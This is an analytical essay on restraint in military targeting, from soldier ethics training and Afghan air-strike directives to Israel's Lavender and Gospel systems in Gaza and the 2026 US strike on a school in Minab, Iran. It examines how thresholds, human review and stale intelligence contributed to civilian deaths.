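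The soldiers might have behaved better by the spring of 2008 even without the course, which came seven to eight months into the deployment. In the first survey, after three or four months in Iraq, 50 percent of the soldiers said they had been attacked or ambushed. In the second, after ten months or more, 51 percent said this had happened at some point in the deployment. The later months may therefore have been much quieter, unless the same soldiers kept getting attacked. The second survey's questions about misconduct covered only the latest three months, so some of the improvement may reflect less fighting.

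Warner and colleagues treat the similar levels of combat as a sign that the two groups were comparable. They also report that, across Iraq, soldiers who had been there longer tended to behave worse, which would make an improvement over time more impressive. This is fair evidence for the course, but it doesn't establish how this brigade would have behaved without it.

Combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment in the study. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7 percent. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher on average than other soldiers, enough to roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no difference once the analysis took combat into account. But only 28 soldiers in the second survey admitted to damaging property or hitting someone, so these estimates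 are rough.

The course can't isolate the effect of teaching values, because it covered the law of war and the rules of engagement as well as the Army's values. Warner and colleagues give most of the credit to the discussions in which leaders explained what they expected. Soldiers might have behaved better afterwards out of conviction, or because their sergeants had made it clear that kicking civilians would get them into trouble.

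### Orders or identity

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war among armed forces, has changed its mind about how much personal values matter. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) advised it to teach the law as a legal and political matter and spend less effort on the values behind it. They thought it was a mistake to see a combatant as "morally autonomous", meaning free to act on personal conscience. In their view, soldiers do what their group expects and their superiors order, and excuse their actions by seeing themselves as victims, pointing to the enemy's crimes, or no longer regarding the enemy as human.

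According to this argument, such excuses easily weaken moral values, while a legal rule sets a limit that everyone can see. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that the best ways to prevent violations were training, strict orders and real punishment for disobeying them. They also thought that violations resulted more often from a lack of clear orders against them, or from a superior's silent permission, than from criminal orders.

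The study drew on a survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and on questionnaires for around a hundred fighters in each of four countries. People everywhere endorsed the general principles but disagreed on specific questions, such as whether it was acceptable to attack civilians who were helping the enemy. This gap is a good reason to distrust training that only produces the right attitudes. However, the fighters were again describing what they thought and intended, so the study could not show whether orders and punishment would close the gap.

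*The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 study by Terry and McQuinn, kept the emphasis on training and discipline but argued for teaching values alongside the law. They write that restraint lasts better when a soldier goes from seeing an act as "against the rules" to seeing it as "not who we are". Much of their evidence on national armies comes from Andrew Bell's research with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army.

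In one experiment, Bell asked soldiers whether to advise their commander to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, some that most of the unit thought it unethical, and some read both. Either message influenced Australian officers more than it influenced the lower ranks, and both together influenced the officers most. In another experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades who held an opinion. Once half the unit agreed, further increases made less difference, so a trainer may not need to convince everyone.

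These results support Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard more than the change in policy suggests, because they show soldiers following the group. The two studies differ on whether an armed force can use that conformity to build restraint or should try to control it with orders. In their 2004 study, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concede that conduct based on conviction lasts longer than conduct based on constraint. Neither study followed the same soldiers over several years, which would be the obvious way to measure how long restraint lasts.

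Bell also found that in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint committed less violence against civilians, even after allowing for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Officers who received more of this training may have cared more about civilians to begin with, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many cadets went along, and were shocked when they later heard the recordings. They would presumably have given better answers on a questionnaire, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. The college has since built stress into its ethics training, and a targeting staff could do the same by running difficult training cases at the end of a long night shift.

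Group identity can also work against the law. Terry and McQuinn warn that loyalty within a small unit can lead members to protect each other from investigators, and that these bonds are especially strong in special forces. A soldier may sincerely believe that "who we are" is a team that gets results and ignores officials who have never been in combat.

### The 2009 limits on air strikes

In Afghanistan, the coalition tried written limits several times before they seemed to work. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which Larry Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, finds that 2005 rules for approving operations and a commander's 2007 directive failed to reduce the worst incidents. Commanders rewrote the directive in 2008, but an incident at Bala Balouk in Farah province in May 2009 showed that they had made little progress. According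 to Type Investigations (2013), that attack and two others in 2008 and 2009 killed as many as 300 civilians, possibly more.

General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander, issued a new directive on 2 July 2009. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) describes it as much clearer than earlier directives about air support for ground troops. Under the new directive, aircrews no longer dropped a bomb just because a ground commander asked for one, as an F-15E pilot says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* they used to do.

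Civilian deaths caused by the coalition had fallen 69 percent by 2012, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. The rate of troop deaths in ground fights was also 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. This is good evidence that the directives did not cause many more soldiers to die waiting for air support, which was the obvious fear. It doesn't rule out a small increase in deaths, because better armour or medical care could have offset it over the same six years.

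The directive's share of the fall in civilian deaths is harder to determine. Lewis also credits better training before deployment, constant attention from senior commanders, and a staff that tracked civilian casualties and looked for their causes. These changes came at about the same time, and any of them might have had little effect alone. Because tracking produced reliable figures only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, a fall measured from an earlier year starts from a doubtful number.

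Lewis found that directives worked better when they dealt with the actual causes of civilian casualties, which is a point in favour of well-written rules. Some guidance did harm by unintentionally removing non-lethal options. Equipment also made a difference. In the first half of 2005, American troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties when they used force against people or vehicles they feared might be a threat, mostly at checkpoints and around convoys. Under the same rules, soldiers have much better options if they carry a warning flare or a dazzling laser, which they can try before deciding whether to fire.

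Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Miscarriage of Civilian Protection?* cites United Nations figures showing that deaths from air strikes in Afghanistan fell by 64 percent from the first half of 2009 to the first half of 2010, but total civilian killings rose. The blog raises the possibility of a perverse side effect, which could occur if, for example, insurgents who no longer feared air strikes moved more freely and killed more people. But the total includes killings by the Taliban, who might have killed more people that year anyway, so the fall in deaths from air strikes is much better evidence about the effect of a rule on air strikes.

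### The loosening of 2017

In 2017 the United States relaxed its criteria for air strikes in Afghanistan. Neta Crawford of the Costs of War Project at Brown University found that annual civilian deaths from air strikes rose 330 percent from 2016 to 2019, according to Courthouse News. Air strikes killed 700 civilians in 2019, more than in any other year since the war began. The US military in Afghanistan rejected Crawford's report as "one-sided".

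Crawford's report links the increase to the looser criteria, but the campaign also changed in other ways. The United States was escalating its attacks on the Taliban while reducing its troops on the ground. The Afghan Air Force was also harming more civilians than ever, and American rules didn't govern its pilots. If the total of 700 includes its strikes, it overstates the effect a change in American rules could have had.

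Changes in the number of strikes need careful interpretation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a force goes from 100 strikes a year to 300, and that one civilian dies for every two strikes in both years. Deaths rise from 50 to 150 although the force takes as much care with each strike as before. A new rule caused the extra deaths if commanders carried out the extra 200 strikes because it allowed them, but not if they would have found grounds for those strikes under the old rule because their superiors wanted a bigger air campaign. Similarly, a limit in 2009 could save lives partly by making strikes rarer, but only if commanders would otherwise have carried out more of them.

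Researchers with access to the strike records could sample strikes from 2018 and 2019 and identify those the earlier criteria would have forbidden. Counting the civilians killed in those strikes would give a much better estimate than comparing yearly totals.

Even without that work, the two changes together are stronger evidence than either is alone. In the same country and against the same enemy, deaths from air strikes fell after commanders tightened the rules and rose after Washington loosened them. If the rules had no effect, other causes would have had to lower deaths the first time and raise them the second. However, senior leaders probably changed their emphasis along with the written rules, and the failures of 2005 to 2008 suggest that the written rules alone would have achieved less.

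### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

People can also stop applying a rule that is still in place. In December 2021 the New York Times reported on Talon Anvil, a secret American cell that directed strikes against the Islamic State. *NYT*, The Week's summary of the investigation, describes three shifts working around the clock in offices in Iraq and Syria, studying drone footage and reports from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The power to order a strike belonged to the highest-ranking enlisted member on duty from Delta Force, an elite Army unit.

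Planned strikes had to go through checks meant to protect civilians, but strikes in self-defence could skip them because troops under fire can't wait. Officials told the Times that Talon Anvil improperly labelled many of its strikes as self-defence, including some on targets far from any fighting, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

Lewis, who had studied civilian deaths in Afghanistan, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly each year the cell operated and reached ten times the rate in similar Afghan operations. The two wars differed in ways that could explain some of this gap. Comparing years within Syria avoids that problem, but the fighting there was also changing.

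General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the campaign, strongly denied that he had neglected civilian casualties. In the Times passages quoted in Countercurrents' *Secret U.S. Drone Strikes Massacred Civilians in Syria, Claims Report* (2021), he pointed out that he had ordered monthly casualty reports to be made public, and he blamed any deaths on "the misfortunes of war". General Joseph Votel, his superior, said that the military had tried to do its best but had very little ability to inspect the site after a strike because so few Americans were on the ground. In these replies, the generals answered the charge of indifference but not the charge about the labels.

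Votel's point also weakens Townsend's. If nobody could inspect most of the sites, the monthly reports were likely to miss deaths, however sincere the command was. The punishments that Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard recommended would have been hard to apply for the same reason.

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the cell's bad strikes. Common Dreams' *Stomach-Wrenching Report Reveals Secret US Strike Command's High Civilian Death Toll* (2021) reports that a former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on hundreds of the cell's missions called the people ordering the strikes "ruthlessly efficient and good at their jobs", but said they also made a lot of bad strikes. The stress of combat also explains little if the cell's members were choosing targets from an office. Operators with higher test scores might have found more targets and pushed them past the checks faster.

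Different values might have helped. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, Air Force analysts argued with the cell, and senior CIA officers complained to its superiors. A pilot's refusal could stop a particular bomb, but it did not change how the cell labelled its strikes. The cell also had its own armed drones, so it didn't always need an outside pilot to agree.

The rule was weak because the people who wanted to strike also decided whether the exception applied. The captain of the Vincennes had a similar exception, but he faced an approaching aircraft and had minutes to decide. Talon Anvil could use its exception repeatedly, even when no friendly troops were near the target. Better software alone would not have fixed this. A targeting platform that sends a strike through the faster process whenever an operator selects "self-defence" would have made the rule easier to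 evade.

The military could have used its own records to check whether strikes were correctly labelled as self-defence, without visiting the sites. For each self-defence strike, an auditor could measure the distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops and assess what threat the target posed to them. A high share of self-defence strikes on one shift would also have been a reason to inquire further. Software could do most of this within a day, but someone outside the cell needs the authority to act on the result. The civilian harm teams that the Pentagon later created and then cut would be well suited to this job.

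## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Talon Anvil found many of its targets by watching drone footage. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers had software that could propose targets much faster. The war there began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The two best-known Israeli systems are Lavender, which concerns people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which concerns buildings. The military and its critics agree that a person approved each target but disagree about what that approval involved.

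### Scores for people, suggestions for buildings

Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, for its article *‘Lavender’* (2024), that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, to find people who resembled them. Someone's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changed their phone or address. But civilians also change phones and addresses when they flee bombing, so these changes probably became less useful as clues once the war began.

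In Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers using this method have confirmed examples of what they are looking for, here militants, but no confirmed examples of anything else. The rest of the population is a mixture of civilians and undiscovered militants, so errors are hard to measure because a high-scoring person who is not a confirmed militant could be either.

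Gospel combines satellite images, intercepted calls and other data, and suggests places for an analyst to examine. According to +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that staff had sometimes produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 in a day. In December 2024, The Washington Post described an algorithm that searched satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

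### How a threshold becomes a list

People are added to the list only after someone chooses a minimum score. For example, with invented numbers, a force might list everyone who scores at least 80, then later lower the threshold to 70 because it is running out of targets.

| | People listed | Militants | Others | Share who are militants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 or more | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
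| Added by lowering the threshold to 70 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Score of 70 or more | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |

Lowering the threshold reduces the accuracy of the whole list from 90 to 77 percent, which a commander might accept, but two out of three of the people added are not militants. Anyone deciding whether to lower a threshold should therefore ask how accurate the added names are, because the average for the whole list hides their much higher error rate. A sample taken from the original list would also overstate the accuracy of the longer one.

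The officers said the military approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that "we attacked at a lower threshold" on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

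The 10 percent error rate from the sample can be applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked only if the sample came from a list with the same threshold and definition, and the military has not published either. If both were the same, Lavender wrongly marked an estimated 3,700 people. That estimate would not be a count of wrongful deaths, because nobody outside the military knows how many people on the list it attacked.

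The sample also did not test for cases in which Lavender correctly identified a member of Hamas but the strike killed someone else. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, who then died in his place.

### Twenty seconds, or up to five hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each suspected junior militant and was only required to check that the target was a man. He reviewed dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Other officers said they were not required to look at the raw intelligence.

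The 20-second check became the most famous detail of the story, but it may mislead readers about the cause of the mistakes. Fifty such checks take about 17 minutes, so they would not have filled B.'s shift, though he may have had plenty of other work. By his account, the check was short because the protocol required so little. An officer with an hour for each target would have made the same mistakes if ordered to check only the voice.

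The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The rules also require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. A spokesman wrote on social media in 2024 that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, found the distinction unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas operative.

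Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. People familiar with the process told The Washington Post that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the "seconds" account was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

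They are right to draw attention to the commanders, but the investigation doesn't refute the officers. One soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as B. had described.

Practice most likely differed between units. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Some officers said they confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender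 alone.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles the accounts in a similar way in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), suggesting that the military describes how the process was meant to work and the officers describe how people used it. Elliott also doubts that lawyers could have kept up. The air force reported 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any time. That would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in the comments that armed forces do not need a lawyer to review every file, and that relying on unnamed sources is risky.

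The pace of those first days is weak evidence about Lavender, because the air force was working through a bank of targets that staff had researched before the war, and the officers themselves said Lavender came into wide use later. Their accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time others say the military approved automatic use of the lists. Either someone misremembered a date or units were relying on the software before they had approval.

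### What commanders fixed and what officers chose

By most accounts, the important decisions came before any officer opened a file.

| Decision | Before 7 October | Early in the war | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to bomb at home | Mainly senior commanders | Militants of any rank | High command |
| Civilian deaths an officer could risk per strike | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20 | High command |
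| Human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction | Two pieces | One, and sometimes none | Rule for the cut to one; below that, practice varied |
| Warning shot on the roof | Standard for some targets | Optional and rare | High command, then officers |
| Lavender's threshold | Not public | Moved up and down | Not public |

Officers could still choose to listen to more calls than the minimum, or to check again just before the strike that the target was at home. One officer told +972 Magazine that he had decided "totally of my own accord" to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets went home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank.

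B. says his orders did not require him to look for evidence against the machine's recommendations, so his quick approvals were not automation bias in the usual sense. A more sceptical officer could have broken the routine, but training officers to be sceptical would have achieved little while their superiors, by B.'s account, shouted for more targets.

### Twenty civilians per strike

The best-established change is to the number of civilian deaths permitted. According to Kingsley, at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Of the military's four risk levels (no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20), the highest became the standard. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces followed the law. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel's existence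 was at stake.

This fits what the intelligence officers had said eight months earlier. They said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. They disagreed about the exact number and said it changed from week to week.

A limit like this can send the deadlier strikes to a higher official, as the old American cut-off number did, or it can serve as permission for every strike below it. Israeli procedure doesn't allow the limit to serve as permission, but A., an officer who worked in a target room, said that it did in practice, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist." A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this daily limit a precaution, while the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might read it as a quota.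 The high command removed it two days after the order.

For many families, the casualty limit mattered more than Lavender's error rate. A. gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose a force makes 100 such strikes from a list that is 90 percent accurate, and everyone in each house dies. The force would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 110 civilians, but 900 would still die. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all 100 strikes, though the militants would survive until someone found them away from their families.

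A limit on civilian deaths also depends on the estimate of how many people are in a building. Staff divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one, and usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its surroundings. On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a three-storey house in a largely deserted district while attacking a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, so the method would have suggested that only a few people remained. According to two survivors, 52 relatives were sheltering inside and at least 42 died. The phone network had failed hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody.

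An officer could have obeyed a strict limit that day and still approved the strike. Better surveillance might have stopped it, and Israeli air force analysts had asked for more drone checks. That month, American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts that the estimates were badly wrong. Eleven officers said that post-strike reviews rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so staff had almost no way to learn how wrong the method was.

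From 5 November 2023, the high command required officers to get special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and it had tightened the rules further by late January. The number of bombs and other munitions used fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May. Because the bombing decreased as the rules tightened, a fall in deaths can't be used to measure the effect of the rules alone.

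### Engineers, linguists and reservists

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had also shifted toward engineering before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had written a book arguing that software could remove the "human bottleneck" in finding targets and replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years. A person familiar with the unit told The Washington Post that by 7 October, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Others said that the unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who resisted AI.

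Language skills matter because militants use slang and code. Hamas members often called a bomb a watermelon, and one of the systems could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic software missed important slang. The software had not completely replaced Arabic speakers, who still listened to many of the calls, but there were far too many for people to follow them all.

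Two former senior commanders said the unit had also lost its "culture of warning", in which a junior analyst could take a concern directly to the unit's commanders. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan to break through the border could not get a meeting with them in time. The former commanders blame the emphasis on AI for much of Israel's surprise on 7 October. They may be right, but intelligence services that did not rely on AI have also ignored good analysts, and officers who disliked Sariel's reforms had a reason to blame the reforms.

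Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with the algorithm's findings couldn't tell which ones they were. This was a smaller problem and would have been much easier to fix by labelling each finding with its source.

Wartime recruitment may have further lowered the skill of the targeting staff. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimony that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. One veteran said that reservists who had never served in intelligence joined the staff and looked for minor targets, including people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. More skilled analysts would presumably have rejected some of these targets, but they could not have made the targets that their commanders wanted any more important.

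The best argument for the software is that an analyst's emotions, such as grief, don't raise its scores. B. said he had more trust in "a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend", and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. But people in the same mood chose the threshold and the casualty limit. Five senior officers described that mood to the Times with the same slang phrase, "harbu darbu", which means attacking without restraint.

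### If the critics are right, and if the military is right

If the critics are right, commanders used a tool meant to direct analysts' attention as a source of targets, and kept a person in the process mainly to confirm the result. The most effective remedies would then have been a fixed threshold, a stronger required check and a lower limit on civilian deaths. Better-qualified officers would have helped most in units that gave them time and permission to investigate. The stricter units fought the same war with much the same software, so nobody had to rely on Lavender alone. Comparing their error rates with those of other units would be a good test of how much the extra checking achieved, but nobody has published the figures.

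If the military is right, analysts confirmed every target independently, and the reports describe violations or misunderstandings. Lavender would then explain much less of the destruction. The main causes would be the wider range of targets, the higher casualty limit, poor estimates of who was in a building, and Hamas's practice of operating among civilians, which the critical officers also described. By the military's account, people carefully and individually approved even the 136 strikes in October 2023 that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, documented as each killing at least 15 people. That was nearly five times as many such strikes as Airwars had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

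A law that only required a person to approve each target would have changed little under either account, because Israel already had that rule. An effective law would need to specify what the person must check, and someone outside the unit would have to verify that the checks took place.

### What the records could settle

The public still has no official figures for Lavender's threshold on any date, how many people were attacked after the system marked them, or how many of those people the military later found to be civilians. Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, which helps explain why nearly all the critical witnesses are anonymous. Some of them may have spoken to more than one newspaper, so agreement between the investigations is weaker evidence than it looks.

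The Israeli military has been slow to investigate its strikes. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster that is openly hostile to Israel, summarises a more recent investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine that first described Lavender. The investigation found that the military had examined about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes, had put no senior officer on trial, and had recorded as militants all the people it killed after the software marked them. If so, the records would make Lavender look accurate however many mistakes it made. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

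Israel has since extended its use of such technology. In March 2026, during the campaign against Iran and in Lebanon, the commander of a military software unit told Ynet, in *Seconds that save lives*, that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now had "the same system with the same data." This makes attacks easier to coordinate, but if an entry is wrong, everyone who might have caught the error sees the same wrong entry.

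The military could settle much of the dispute over approvals, without revealing how it gathers intelligence, by letting an independent auditor examine a random sample of strikes from October and November 2023. For each strike, the auditor would record the threshold in force, the evidence attached to the file, and the time between the last check and the strike. Computer logs may also show how long each file was open, although an analyst can leave a file open without reading it.

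## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation from September, calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. The information behind the strike was wrong years before any software ranked it, whereas the argument about Gaza is over how carefully officers checked what the software suggested.

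Nearly everything known about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March, and people involved in it told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it as of early December. Under a House bill, the Pentagon would have to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days would not start until somebody declared the report complete, and in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

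### The morning of the strike

The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the sequence of events. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father who had come for his two sons remembered arriving just before the strike, at about 11:20. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, later named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168.

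The father heard one blast and then two more, five or ten seconds later. A preschool teacher quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* heard two almost together. Unless the gap was much longer than these witnesses remember, both missiles were already in the air when the first hit, so nobody ordered the second after seeing what the first had done. Planners often assign two missiles to a building when they want to be sure of destroying it. Some accounts call the strike a "double tap", but that term usually means a second strike timed to catch survivors and rescuers.

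### What Maven does

US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines intelligence from many sources into a single picture that commanders use to choose targets and coordinate attacks. While Centcom was planning the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. By then, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

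Maven is a decision-support system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that people would always decide what to shoot and when. That may be true of Minab. But Maven processes the intelligence that staff enter before people review the results, so a false one-line database entry can reach reviewers as a priority target with exact coordinates. The ranking is not further evidence that the entry is true, but it can make the entry look as if somebody has checked it.

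There is no good evidence that Maven found the school by itself. The United States had spent decades preparing targets for a war with Iran, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a list. By Bloomberg's account, the site was entered into Maven with its old military label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. So the software probably affected the timing of the strike more than whether it happened. The timing mattered because state media had announced by 10:15 that morning that schools were closed, and a strike on the second day would probably have hit an empty building.

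### The site's record

The building once belonged to the military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite pictures from 2013 that show the school and a Revolutionary Guard navy base in one compound. By early 2016 the school had a wall around it and its own entrances. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and lines for assembly. From then on, anyone who looked at a current commercial photograph had good reason to think it was a school.

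In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff rely on. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the people who develop targets never learned of it. CNN's sources say that a separate surveillance tool also picked up the changes and that those findings never reached the database either. They may be describing a second missed warning or the same one.

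The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the target database. Each site in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. Someone familiar with the process told the Post that, for Minab, this was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. If people inside the system were equally unsure, each office could easily have assumed that the other was responsible.

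Accounts also differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One of the Post's sources said the file described a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the site was labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, UN investigators reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was there. Intelligence about a commander's whereabouts is recent, so if the UN account is right, updating the old record might not have been enough. Somebody would also have had to question a new report.

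Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" cruise missile base. The Associated Press also places it inside the same outer walls as a Guard base. This location helps explain how the building stayed in a military file, but it doesn't make the school a lawful target. The UN investigators found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes.

### The safeguards one by one

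| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the analyst's notes and the target database | Absent | The 2019 remarks stayed in a separate system |
| Routine updating of the entry | Assigned to an agency | The military label stayed in place |
| Fresh vetting of old targets | Optional | It may not have taken place |
| Prompts to re-verify old intelligence | Bypassed | Officials set them aside, CNN's sources say |
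| Check against the no-strike list | Required, but the list was out of date | It did not stop the strike |
| Review by civilian harm staff | Customary, not mandatory | Nobody on the team saw the site |
| A check by Maven for stale data | Absent, according to Palantir | Some staff expected one |
| Legal review and a commander's approval | Required | The target went through |

Most troubling, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated intelligence, that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. It would help to know how many warnings there were. If the platform flagged every entry older than a couple of years, it may have flagged most of the Iran list, which wouldn't have helped staff pick out the bad targets. Even then, officials who dismissed all the warnings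 would have known that they were attacking on old information.

American doctrine makes vetting optional, and nobody seems to have doubted this target enough to order it. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have had updated vetting.

Staff were supposed to check targets against the list of protected sites, but Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Hegseth's cuts then stopped the office's work on updating it. Since the target developers did not know that the building was a school, either the list lacked the school or nobody matched its entry to the target's. In either case, staff could have followed the rule and still attacked.

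Investigators found that outdated imagery had contributed to the attack. A 2015 instruction set a 90-day limit on the age of images used for damage estimates, but the Pentagon has since replaced it. Either the replacement kept the limit and someone at Centcom broke or waived it, or the Pentagon dropped a rule that would have given an analyst a recent picture of a playground.

A three-star officer usually approves such targets, though it is still unclear who approved this one. Lawyers and commanders who read the same false entry as everyone else had no legal reason to object.

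### Who was supposed to notice

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, people were waiting for an alert that the engineers had never built, and the West Point experiment couldn't test for that kind of automation bias.

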